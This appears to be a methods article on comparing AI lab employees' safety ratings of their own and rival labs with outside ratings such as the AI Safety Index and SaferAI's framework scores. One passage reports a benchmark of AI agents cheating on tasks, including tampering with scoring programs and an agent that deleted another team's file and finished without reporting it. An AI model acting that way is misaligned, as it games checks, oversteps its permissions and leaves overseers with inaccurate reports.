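Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that opposes such a ban may still work carefully, so this indicator partly measures agreement with a policy. Each indicator probably has little effect on the overall score. If the reviewers weighted all ten equally, raising one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is less than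 the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered the survey, leads Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The reviewers' actual weights are unknown, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the effect exactly.

Outsiders also cannot calculate how well the reviewers agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose five reviewers give Lab A an average grade of 2.0. They could all have given it Cs, or they could have given it two As, a C and two Fs. If Lab A's staff rate it at the equivalent of a B, they are more generous than every reviewer in the first case but stricter than two of the reviewers in the second. The Index's actual reviewers disagreed at least sometimes. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers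 there. Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers be franker about powerful companies, since nobody can trace a grade to them.

A strict reviewer does not distort comparisons between companies much, because each reviewer grades every company in the domains they take on. Comparisons between domains are more easily distorted because different reviewers grade different domains. The low grades for existential safety, for example, may partly reflect stricter reviewers.

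The Future of Life Institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such screening can exclude people who would profit from a good grade, but not people with strong views. On the index's web page, the reviewer David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may well be right, and anyone who studies the evidence closely is likely to form an opinion. But a panel of stern critics would give lower grades than most people would. Lab staff might then rate all labs, including rivals, above the panel's grades because the two groups have different standards, without any favoritism.

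Outside raters could also favor a particular lab. Many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, as Olson noted, and people at these organisations may share Anthropic's way of thinking about risk. The panel's comments are some evidence against this. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its safety commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements". Still, Anthropic ranked first, and the reviewers knew which lab's evidence they were reading. Its reputation may have influenced some reviewers, as a skater's reputation seems to influence figure skating judges.

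Two features of the Index make it a better benchmark than these criticisms suggest. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so adding a worse company to the list does not raise the other companies' grades. The institute also keeps the indicators and reviewers fairly stable, which makes it possible to check whether the results repeat. It carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, and only one of the seven reviewers was new. In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. In the winter 2025 edition, they scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. The order of the top three has stayed the same for three editions in a row.

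Scores for lower-ranked labs are less steady. DeepSeek scored 0.37, then 1.02, then 0.47. Its practices may have improved and then worsened, or the grades may be unreliable when reviewers have little evidence. The steadier scores at the top could also be inaccurate, since mostly the same reviewers judging mostly the same indicators could repeat their mistakes.

### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

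SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, has a much narrower rating that scores frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

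Each criterion gets a score from 0% if the framework does not mention it to 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A firm commitment to do something scores higher than a statement that the company may consider it. SaferAI weights the criteria by importance and combines them into four equally weighted dimensions:

- risk identification, which covers how the company finds and models possible risks
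- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk it will accept and which test results would require it to act
- risk treatment, which covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work
- risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Scores are low partly because the benchmark describes the practices of mature high-risk industries, and managing the risks of AI is a new field. But a company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score a little over half, which means that much of what individual frameworks lack already exists elsewhere in the industry.

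Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Index:

| Company | Index, overall score | Index, safety frameworks grade | SaferAI, framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

Google DeepMind scores far above Meta in the Index but one point below it in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments to modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's more often uses wording that leaves the company discretion. The Index also covers research, testing and conduct, which SaferAI's ratings don't cover.

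A one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, means little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so about three such changes would equal Anthropic's lead. Careful readers could easily disagree about three passages of policy text. OpenAI's 13-point lead over Google DeepMind is much harder to attribute to a few debatable ratings.

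SaferAI's earlier results look similar. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports July 2025 scores of 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta. Those ratings already used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta had risen from 14% the year before, according to MLex, but the increase is hard to interpret because SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered everything a company had published, including research papers, while the later ones cover only frameworks.

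Companies also revise their frameworks. The 34% for Anthropic applies to a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and the Index's reviewers had seen that change when they gave the company's framework a B−. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. A survey should use the ratings that match the policy in force when staff answer, or ask staff about the older version by name.

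SaferAI's method is more transparent than the Index's. SaferAI publishes a score, the supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a skeptical employee can look up why a lab lost points. However, readers can't tell from the scores how much independent raters would agree, because one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

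The main weakness of SaferAI's ratings as a benchmark for staff opinion is that they assess a company's written framework, which can differ from what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. A lab may also do careful work that its framework does not mention. Even a commitment that a lab keeps may achieve little if its danger threshold is too high, and SaferAI's criteria cover only whether the framework sets a threshold. If staff rate their lab's safety practice far above SaferAI's score, the reason may simply be that SaferAI rated the framework instead of the practice.

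SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, which then came third of the twelve companies with 24%. This need not be favoritism, because people who help draft a framework will naturally include what they think a good one needs, and SaferAI's criteria reward the same things. But SaferAI did not judge G42 as an outsider, as it did the other eleven companies, so G42's score would be a poor benchmark for a survey of G42's staff.

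### Why two outside ratings may count as little more than one

SaferAI's ratings and the Index's grades for safety frameworks are not fully independent. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators in that domain, and SaferAI gave the institute its underlying evidence. The Index's reviewers did their own grading, but if SaferAI overlooked a relevant passage, they may well have overlooked it too. If a lab's staff rate its framework higher than both SaferAI and the reviewers do, the two lower ratings are therefore not two independent assessments against the staff's view.

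Other domains of the Index also draw on outside groups. AIWI supported the research on whistleblower policies, Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch supplied a list of safety research, and the Center for AI Safety and Stanford provided benchmarks. Borrowing established work is sensible, but an analyst who collects several external ratings should check where each gets its evidence before treating agreement among them as confirmation.

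Assessors can use much the same indicators but very different scales. Anthropic's framework earned a B− from the Index's reviewers and 34% from SaferAI. The Index's reviewers assessed a newer version of the policy, but differing standards probably explain more of the gap, since the newer version had weaker pause commitments and still got the better-looking grade. Staff who gave the framework 6 out of 10 might seem modest compared with the B− and boastful compared with the 34%, so comparing staff ratings with either requires a way to convert between scales.

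### When outside judgments conflict

Tests of models can rank AI labs differently than company grades do. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

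OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, InternetUA reported. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on this measure, although Anthropic leads the Index. Both results can hold because a company can have better governance and still release a model that cheats more.

The difference between the two companies' models may also depend on very few scenarios. Gray Swan averages the cheating rates across the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a Claude model cheated in 83% of runs and Astra in none could produce the entire gap of 3.3 percentage points. One scenario could not account for the far higher rates at the other end of the list, such as 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

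Tests of individual models are hard to use as a benchmark for a whole company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An analyst who wants one figure for Google DeepMind has to choose a model or combine several, and that choice could make the company's staff look accurate or badly biased. The safest solution is to ask staff about a named model.

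Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a scenario is fair. Gray Swan has an independence policy, though the tracker's changelog mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that a company with its own models may have contributed to the benchmark.

Doubts about independence affect the whole field of model testing. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. The Index's reviewers also questioned the independence of testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access or income has some of the same reasons to rate it favorably as the lab's employees do.

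In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety judged Anthropic much more harshly, calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Some of the Index's reviewers made much the same complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI. The statement is consistent with Anthropic's C+ in the Index, which was the highest grade among nine companies but doesn't establish that Anthropic is safe.

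The statement is a poor benchmark for staff ratings. It concerns only one company, so it does not show whether the signers consider OpenAI or Meta safer. People who disagreed had nothing to sign, so even a long list of names would not show how common the opinion is among experts. The statement does help in judging claims that outsiders are biased for or against Anthropic. The organization behind it also supplies benchmarks for the Index in which Anthropic ranks first, so outside critics are not simply supporters or opponents of the company.

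### Choosing a rating for each survey question

A survey will produce clearer results if its designers choose the external ratings first and write questions to match them. No external rating closely matches a general question such as "How safe is this lab?", because the Index's overall score combines six subjects with weights that few employees would have in mind. More specific questions are easier to match. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which closely matches a question that staff could answer.

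Some questions have no adequate external rating. Outsiders see little of how a lab secures its model weights, and nobody has yet seen a lab handle AI far more powerful than today's. For these questions, a cross-rating survey has to rely on lab employees' ratings of each other's labs and on its own panel of unaffiliated experts.

| Survey question | Closest external rating | Main reason for caution |
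|---|---|---|
| How thoroughly does the lab test its models for dangerous capabilities? | Index, risk assessment domain | Reviewers see mostly what the lab publishes |
| How specific and firm are the lab's written safety commitments? | SaferAI | The lab may have changed its framework since SaferAI scored it, and the Index is not an independent check |
| How open is the lab about its models, risks and incidents? | Index, information sharing domain | The domain also rewards answering the institute's survey and endorsing a policy statement |
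| Can employees raise safety concerns without retaliation? | Index, governance domain | Employees may know more than the reviewers, and the domain also covers legal structure |
| How often does a named model cheat on its tasks? | Gray Swan | Small differences may come from one or two scenarios |
| How well does a named model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones? | Artificial Analysis | Refusals are only a small part of safety |
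| How well does the lab protect its model weights? | None for actual security; SaferAI scores the written commitments | Labs keep most details secret |
| Would you trust the lab with AI far more powerful than today's? | None; the Index's existential safety domain is the nearest | Reviewers grade plans and research, while the question asks for a prediction |

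## Comparing staff ratings with an outside rating

A gap between staff ratings and an outside rating is easiest to interpret when staff and the outside raters judged the same thing, over the same period, on the same scale. Published ratings don't come with a matching survey question for staff, so the analyst has to write one.

### Writing a question that matches the rating

The analyst starts by choosing one domain of the rating, such as risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A survey question matching the institute's definition of that domain would be: "How rigorously and comprehensively has each company identified and assessed the risks of its current flagship model? Judge what the company has done, not what it has promised." The survey should list the domain's six indicators under the question and let staff decide how much each one counts, as the reviewers did.

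Writing the survey question from the indicators is safer than writing it from the definition alone. The Index defines its governance domain as how openly companies share information and how well their public messaging fits responsible governance, but the domain's four indicators cover legal structure and whistleblowing. If a survey used only the definition, staff would grade their lab's openness, and the analyst would compare their answers with a grade for legal structure and whistleblowing.

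The question also needs to specify a date. The flagship models in the July 2026 edition included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and employees who answer in December may be thinking of newer models unless the question lists the older ones. Even if it does, later events may still affect their answers.

A better solution is to run the survey after the evidence closes and before the grades come out. This window was about a month for the July edition. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025 and published in December. Staff who answer in that window know about roughly the same events as the reviewers and can't have seen the new grades. If the survey has to run later, staff should rate every lab before being shown any published grade, because a grade they have just read may move their ratings closer to it. Researchers can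 ask at the end whether staff already knew the grades.

### Why a letter cannot be subtracted from a number

Suppose Lab A's staff give its risk assessment 7 out of 10 and outside reviewers give it a C+. In many American schools 70% is a C−, which would make the staff slightly stricter than the reviewers. But the Index's numerical scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and seven tenths of 4.3 is about 3.0, a B, which would make the staff more generous. We can't tell from the data which conversion is right.

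Matching the steps of two scales from the top down doesn't make their ratings comparable. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compares two ratings of nearly 2,400 hospitals, one with letters from A to F and one with one to five stars. 29% of the hospitals got an A, but only 14% got five stars. At the bottom, only six got an F, while 171 got one star. An A was therefore much easier to get than five stars, and an F was much harder to get than one star.

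The best remedy is to have staff use the assessor's own scale, with the same description of each level. SaferAI's scale suits this well because it describes each level. Stelling and colleagues give a framework 25% on a criterion if it addresses the criterion partially and with limited information, 50% if moderately but with important gaps, and 75% if well and in substantial detail. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, which staff and outsiders could both use.

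People can still apply the same words differently. In *Work Climate, Improved Communication, and Cohesive Work Linked with Patient Safety Culture*, 85.5% of staff at a sports medicine hospital rated its patient safety excellent or very good. The paper cites other studies in which that share ranged from 20% among intensive-care nurses in Egypt to 87.3% at a university hospital in Pakistan. Each group rated its own hospital, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from safety and how much from how strictly staff grade.

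If the scales already differ, the analyst can compare ranks or standardized scores instead. A standardized score is a rating's distance from the average of its set, measured in standard deviations. A cruder option is to check only whether staff and the assessor each place the lab above its rivals' average. This option borrows from the decision-theoretic approach in the talk *Self-enhancement*, which distinguishes being biased towards rating oneself highly from being wrong to do so.

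To see what each remedy loses, suppose an outside assessor scores the four invented labs 5.5, 5, 4 and 2.5 out of 10. As before, their staff rate them 7.5, 7, 6 and 5.

| Method | Result for Labs A to D (invented data) | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale | Staff exceed the assessor by 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5 | Little, if both groups understand the levels in the same way |
| Ranks | No gap at any lab, since both orders are A, B, C, D | The size of every difference, and any generosity all staff share |
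| Standardized scores | Every gap is within 0.2 standard deviations of zero | The average gap, because these gaps always average zero |
| Above or below rivals' average | Only Lab C's staff disagree with the assessor | The size of any bias |

Staff ratings differ from the outside rating by at least two points at every lab, but the gap almost disappears when the ratings are converted to ranks or standardized scores. Only Lab C stands out under the last method, and its staff had the smallest own-lab effect in the cross-rating survey.

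### Splitting each gap into three parts

On the same scale, the four labs look almost equally biased. The cross-rating survey shows that they are not. Each lab's gap is the sum of its staff's leniency, the amount by which its agreed score exceeds the external score, and the own-lab effect:

| Lab (invented data) | Own rating minus external score | Leniency | Agreed score minus external score | Own-lab effect |
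|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Lab A's staff rate their employer 2 points higher than the outside assessor does. Staff of the other labs also rate Lab A more highly than the assessor, giving it an agreed score of 7 against the assessor's 5.5, which accounts for 1.5 points. Lab A's staff are strict raters, which lowers their rating by 0.5. The own-lab effect, which is specific to staff rating their own employer, adds 1 point. Lab C has the same total gap, but 0.5 points of it come from staff who rate everyone generously, and its own-lab effect is 0.5. Lab D has a gap of 2.5 points and an own-lab effect of 2.

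An analyst who asked staff only about their own employer would have the first column but could not calculate the rest. Equal gaps would look like equal favoritism, and the analyst could mistake a lab with strict staff and a harsh assessor for one with loyal staff.

Studies of hospitals have compared insiders' opinions with outside measures. Jha and colleagues surveyed the chairs of English hospital boards (132 of 171 responded) and found that they tended to greatly overestimate their hospitals' performance on quality. An earlier survey of American chairs found much the same. Loyalty isn't the only possible explanation. A chair who doesn't know the hospital's results could also easily guess too high, and Jha and colleagues recommend strengthening boards' expertise in quality.

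### The industry-wide gap

In the invented data, staff rate labs other than their own an average of 1.0 point above the external scores. A cross-rating survey alone cannot reveal this industry-wide gap. Suppose the staff of every lab added another point to every rating they gave because they all thought AI development safer than it is. The agreed scores would rise by a point, but every leniency and own-lab effect would stay the same, so the survey would look normal. Only the comparison with the external rating would show the shift, with the gap growing from 1.0 to 2.0.

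The gap doesn't show who is wrong, because an assessor who took a point off every lab would produce the same gap as staff who added one. Staff might be too generous because they share an optimistic view of their industry, or they might know about good work across the industry that outsiders can't see. The assessor might also have set a very high standard on purpose, as SaferAI did by basing its criteria on mature high-risk industries.

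A reference target can narrow down the explanations. In the version where Lab A's staff are simply strict, staff of the four labs gave the invented drug manufacturer an average of 6. If the assessor gives it 5, the assessor is also a point harsher than staff on a company outside AI, so staff and the assessor probably use the scale differently. If the assessor gives it 6 as well, they disagree about AI labs in particular. Neither result proves that staff or the assessor judged the labs correctly.

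The external scores also allow a second estimate of own-lab effects that doesn't rely on rival labs' staff to judge each lab's quality. The analyst calculates how much higher staff rate their own lab than the assessor does, then subtracts how much higher they rate the other labs on average. Lab A's staff rate their own lab 2.0 higher than the assessor does. They rate B, C and D higher by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.33, so their own-lab effect is 1.67.

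The same calculation gives 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 1.33 for D. The results for B and C are unchanged, but A now has a larger effect than D. Rivals' staff see a difference of 4 points between Labs A and D, while the assessor sees only 3. If the assessor is right, Lab A deserves less of its staff's praise than rivals' ratings imply, and Lab D deserves more. An analyst should report both sets of estimates, and should not name the most biased staff if the two sets differ on which staff that is.

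### Faults of difference scores

Subtracting one rating from another gives a difference score. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, traced criticism of such scores back nearly 40 years. He was replying to Tisak and Smith, who had suggested ways to keep using difference scores and argued that critics overstated some of the problems.

The gap between staff and outside ratings can be much less reliable than either rating. Staff and outside assessors usually agree to some extent about which labs are better, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this agreement but keeps the errors in both. Suppose that 80% of the variation in each set of ratings is real and 20% is error, that both sets vary equally, and that their correlation is 0.6. Only half of the variation in the gaps is then real. Small differences between labs' gaps therefore deserve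 little weight, even if each rating seems reliable by itself.

Errors in the external score can also look like staff bias. If an assessor scores a lab half a point too low, the gap between its staff's rating and the external score grows by half a point, so labs with undeservedly low scores will seem to have the most biased staff. Changes in the score have a similar effect. DeepSeek's score rose and then fell over the last three editions of the Index, so if its staff's opinion had stayed the same, they would have appeared to become less biased and then more biased again.

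Using the gap to explain something else creates another problem. Suppose staff at labs with larger gaps report fewer safety concerns, and an analyst concludes that favoritism keeps them quiet. People who think well of their employer, rightly or wrongly, may also see fewer problems to report. Their high ratings would produce the same correlation, because the gap is calculated from them. *Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018) found that many supposed effects of self-enhancement were effects of a positive self-view alone.

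That paper's remedy, condition-based regression, uses the two ratings as separate predictors. To blame favoritism, the analyst would have to find that reports fall as the staff rating rises and that, among labs with the same staff rating, those with worse external scores have fewer reports. The Index covers only nine companies, too few to test this with much confidence.

### Regression and errors in the yardstick

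Subtraction also assumes that a lab one point better on the external scale should get exactly one more point from its staff. Regression instead estimates how much staff ratings rise with the external score. Edwards's *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology* recommends keeping the two measures separate in research on how well people fit their workplaces, where difference scores are common.

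For the invented labs, however, a simple regression hides almost all of the favoritism. The line that best predicts staff's ratings of their own labs starts at 2.83 and rises by 0.83 for each external point. Lab A's and Lab D's staff ratings are each 0.1 above the line, Lab B's are on it and Lab C's are 0.2 below it. Lab D's large own-lab effect raises the low end of the line, so most of that effect doesn't appear as distance from the line. These distances always average zero, as standardized scores do, so they can't show whether staff overrate their employers on average.

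Error in the external scores also flattens the regression line. If a fifth of the variation in those scores is random error, a true slope of 1 will be estimated as about 0.8. Cribbie and Jamieson describe the consequences for studies that test two groups before and after some event. If the groups start 20 points apart and the slope is 0.5, the regression predicts a gap of only 10 points at the end. An analyst who uses regression can therefore reach a different conclusion from one who subtracts the first score from the second.

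Suppose an outside assessor rates Lab A 1.5 points above Lab C, and A's staff rate their lab 1.5 points higher than C's staff rate theirs. Subtracting the outside ratings from the staff ratings gives both groups the same bias. An analyst who instead uses a regression slope of 0.5 would expect the staff ratings to differ by only 0.75 points and would conclude that A's staff were 0.75 points more biased. If the slope is that low only because the outside ratings contain errors, the analyst has mistaken part of Lab A's real lead for bias.

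Analysts can correct a slope for error in the external scores if they know how reliable those scores are. Comparing successive editions of the Index gives a rough estimate of its reliability. Scores for the eight companies in both of the latest two editions correlate at 0.96, mostly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score far above the rest. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.14. Five companies are a very small sample, and their practices may have changed between editions, but the Index seems much better at separating the leaders from the rest than at ranking the rest.

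With so few labs, it is better to estimate the slope from the ratings staff give rival labs, which loyalty to their own employer does not directly affect. In the invented data, agreed scores rise by 1.29 for each external point. Using this line to convert the external scores to the staff's scale, and then allowing for leniency, gives own-lab effects of 1.1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C and 2.0 for D. These are close to the original estimates, and the regression no longer obscures Lab D's favoritism. But the conversion also removes the industry-wide gap, so the analyst has to report that separately.

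### Using a second rating

A gap that appears with only one assessor may reflect that assessor's peculiarities, because outside ratings can disagree widely. The two hospital ratings differed by at least one step for 70% of hospitals and by two or more for 25%. Their different scales explain some of this, but the correlation between the hospitals' ranks was also only 0.37. Staff who agreed with one rating of their hospital could easily have seemed boastful when compared with the other.

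Taylor and colleagues (2003) describe a study in which John and Robins asked people to rate their own performance in a managerial group discussion, and compared these self-ratings with ratings by the other group members and by outside staff members. A survey of AI labs can similarly compare employees' ratings of their own lab with ratings by rivals' employees and outside assessors, and add a second assessor.

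The analyst should ask staff a separate question that matches the subject of the second rating. If one general answer is compared with both the Index and SaferAI's ratings, differences in subject will look like differences between assessors. The analyst should also calculate the gap for each rating before considering any average, which could hide these differences in subject. For example, SaferAI scores Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's, but Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. If Meta's staff said their company was about as good as Google DeepMind, their answer would fit SaferAI's ratings but look inflated next to AI Lab Watch's. AI Lab Watch covers much more than frameworks, so the analyst should check which subject the staff had in mind.

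Which of two labs ranks higher can depend on which part of their frameworks is rated. Google DeepMind's framework scores higher than Meta's on risk treatment, which covers safeguards (27% to 20%), but lower on risk governance, which covers who makes and checks decisions (11% to 15%). A survey question should therefore specify which part staff are to rate.

### Repeating the comparison with later editions

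Repeating the survey with each edition of the Index would show whether a gap lasts, but the Index's scores can also change between editions. The average score of the eight companies in both of the latest editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. If staff had given the same ratings both times, the industry-wide gap would still have widened by about 0.16 grade points. Including Mistral, which entered with the lowest score, would make the gap seem to widen further, so an analyst should compare only the labs that appear in both editions.

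Some of the change in scores may come from disclosure. xAI answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition but not for the July 2026 one, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta answered only for the July edition, and its score rose by 0.22. Other things changed too, including Meta's publication of a fuller framework and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to create sexual images of minors. The scores alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

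A survey question can also stop matching the Index when the Index changes. The current harms domain grew from seven indicators to nine when the institute added safety incidents and military use, so a question written for the old domain would no longer fit. The review panel also changed slightly, so when Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, the cause could have been weaker testing, stricter reviewers or both.

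These changes do not alter own-lab effects calculated from the cross-rating survey. Suppose the assessor raises Lab D's score from 2.5 to 3.5 in the next edition and all staff ratings stay the same. The gap between D's staff and the assessor falls from 2.5 to 1.5, but their own-lab effect is still 2.0. If the own-lab effect falls in the next survey, staff are rating their employer lower relative to how everyone else rates it.

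## Separating favoritism from inside knowledge and self-selection

Lab D's staff have the largest own-lab effect in the invented survey, 2.0 points, but the survey can't show how much of it comes from favoritism rather than inside knowledge, self-selection, different standards or strategic answering. Seven tests can help separate these explanations. Each has a different weakness, so it is worth running several.

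### How far to trust what insiders know

The main argument for trusting staff is that they see more than outsiders. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outside assessors could read those reports, but Robinson presumably also saw the tests, arguments and deadlines behind them.

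But what staff see can also lower their ratings. Robinson concluded that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which quoted both men, observed that such insiders have the clearest view of AI's progress and also the strongest incentives to keep the race going.

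Labs have reason to publicize their good work and keep quiet about their failures, so the facts only staff know may be worse, on average, than the public ones. There are exceptions, such as good security measures that a lab hides so as not to help thieves. Still, inside knowledge could explain a positive own-lab effect at every lab only if every lab were better than it looks to its rivals. Knowledge alone would more plausibly produce positive effects at some labs and negative ones at others.

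### Questions that anyone can answer from public documents

Inside knowledge shouldn't matter for questions about the public record. A survey could ask staff 20 yes-or-no questions about each lab, such as whether it published test results with its latest model or whether its safety framework states how much risk the lab will accept. The true answer should be favorable to the lab for half of the questions and unfavorable for the other half. The analyst then counts the mistakes that make a lab look better than it is and subtracts the number that make it look worse.

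In an invented example, Lab D's staff answer factual questions about their own lab and its rivals. On average, they make four mistakes about their own lab, three of which flatter it, and six about each rival, three of which flatter the rival. They make fewer mistakes about Lab D because they know it better, but most of those mistakes favor it, while their mistakes about rivals are evenly split. Favoritism could explain this difference. Different standards can't explain it, because the questions have right answers. Strategic answering could also explain it, but a small prize for correct answers would give staff who know the truth a reason to report it.

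The main weakness is that a rating depends on much more than facts. A loyal employee may know about every promise the lab has broken and have an excuse for each. Employees can also rate their lab too highly without being loyal to it. Those who get most of their news about the lab from the lab itself will pick up its errors in its own favor, and those who joined because of a mistaken good impression may still have it.

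A variant also tests judgment by having everyone read the same two pages of public evidence about each lab and rate the labs on those pages alone. If the own-lab effect is as large as in the ordinary survey, inside knowledge probably isn't its main cause, though staff may find it hard to set aside what they know.

### Scored forecasts

Staff can use everything they know when they make forecasts, and the analyst can later check whether that knowledge made them accurate. Labs often promise to do something by a certain date, such as publish a safety framework or complete an outside audit. Staff of every lab estimate the chance that each lab will keep each promise, and someone with no ties to the labs records which promises are kept.

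Suppose Lab A's staff give an average 80% chance that their lab will meet each of ten commitments with deadlines, and an average 50% chance that rivals will meet each of ten similar commitments. Lab A then meets six and the rivals meet five. The forecasts were 20 points too high for Lab A and right on average for the rivals. The staff were right to expect more of their own lab, but they expected a lead of 30 points and the actual lead was 10.

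The average error measures bias but not knowledge. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, helps measure knowledge. It counts a kept commitment as 1 and a broken one as 0, and averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. If Lab A's staff gave each of their lab's commitments 80%, they would score 0.28, which is worse. But if they gave 95% to each of the six commitments the lab kept and 57.5% to each of the four it broke, they would score 0.13. Their average forecast would still be 80%, which is 20 points too high, so they would be too optimistic about their lab despite knowing a great deal about it.

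Staff with inside knowledge should earn good Brier scores with no consistent error in either direction, while staff who favor their own lab should make forecasts that are too high for it. Prizes based on the Brier score also discourage strategic answers, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Ten commitments are too few to rule out chance, however. If each had an 80% chance of being met, a lab would meet six or fewer about 12% of the time. With 50 commitments, it would meet 30 or fewer only about one time in a thousand. Both figures assume that the commitments succeed or fail independently. One delayed launch could break several commitments at once, so in practice the evidence would be weaker.

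Forecasts have a more basic weakness, which is that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects whether or not they feel loyal to their employer. The analyst can reduce this bias by leaving out staff who work on the commitment in question. Forecasts also can't separate favoritism from self-selection, since people who joined because they overestimated the lab will make the same errors as people who came to overestimate it after joining.

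### Ratings before the first day and after three years

Researchers can measure self-selection by surveying people who have accepted a job but not yet started, then surveying them again every year. Suppose their own-lab effect is 0.8 points before they start, counting the future employer as their own lab, and 1.1 points after three years. Then an overall change after joining can account for at most 0.3 of the 1.1 points. An analyst who surveyed them only after three years might have attributed all 1.1 points to working there.

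This holds only if the researchers also follow the people who leave. Suppose that 100 new hires start with an average effect of 0.8. The 60 who will stay for three years average 1.1, and the 40 who will leave average 0.35. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average will rise to 1.1 because the less enthusiastic people left. Labs do lose many people this quickly. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

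If self-selection fully explains the gap between insiders' and external ratings, the gap should exist before employees join the lab and stay the same size afterward. Favoritism should widen it as employees become attached to the lab. Inside knowledge could widen or narrow it, probably most in the first months, when new staff have the most to learn. Strategic answering might begin once employees have shares to protect.

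The main weakness is that the 0.3 is a net change. Loyalty could have added 0.8 while bad news took away 0.5. People may also start to feel loyal when they accept the offer, in which case some of the initial 0.8 is already favoritism. Surveying applicants before they hear back from the lab would avoid the second problem.

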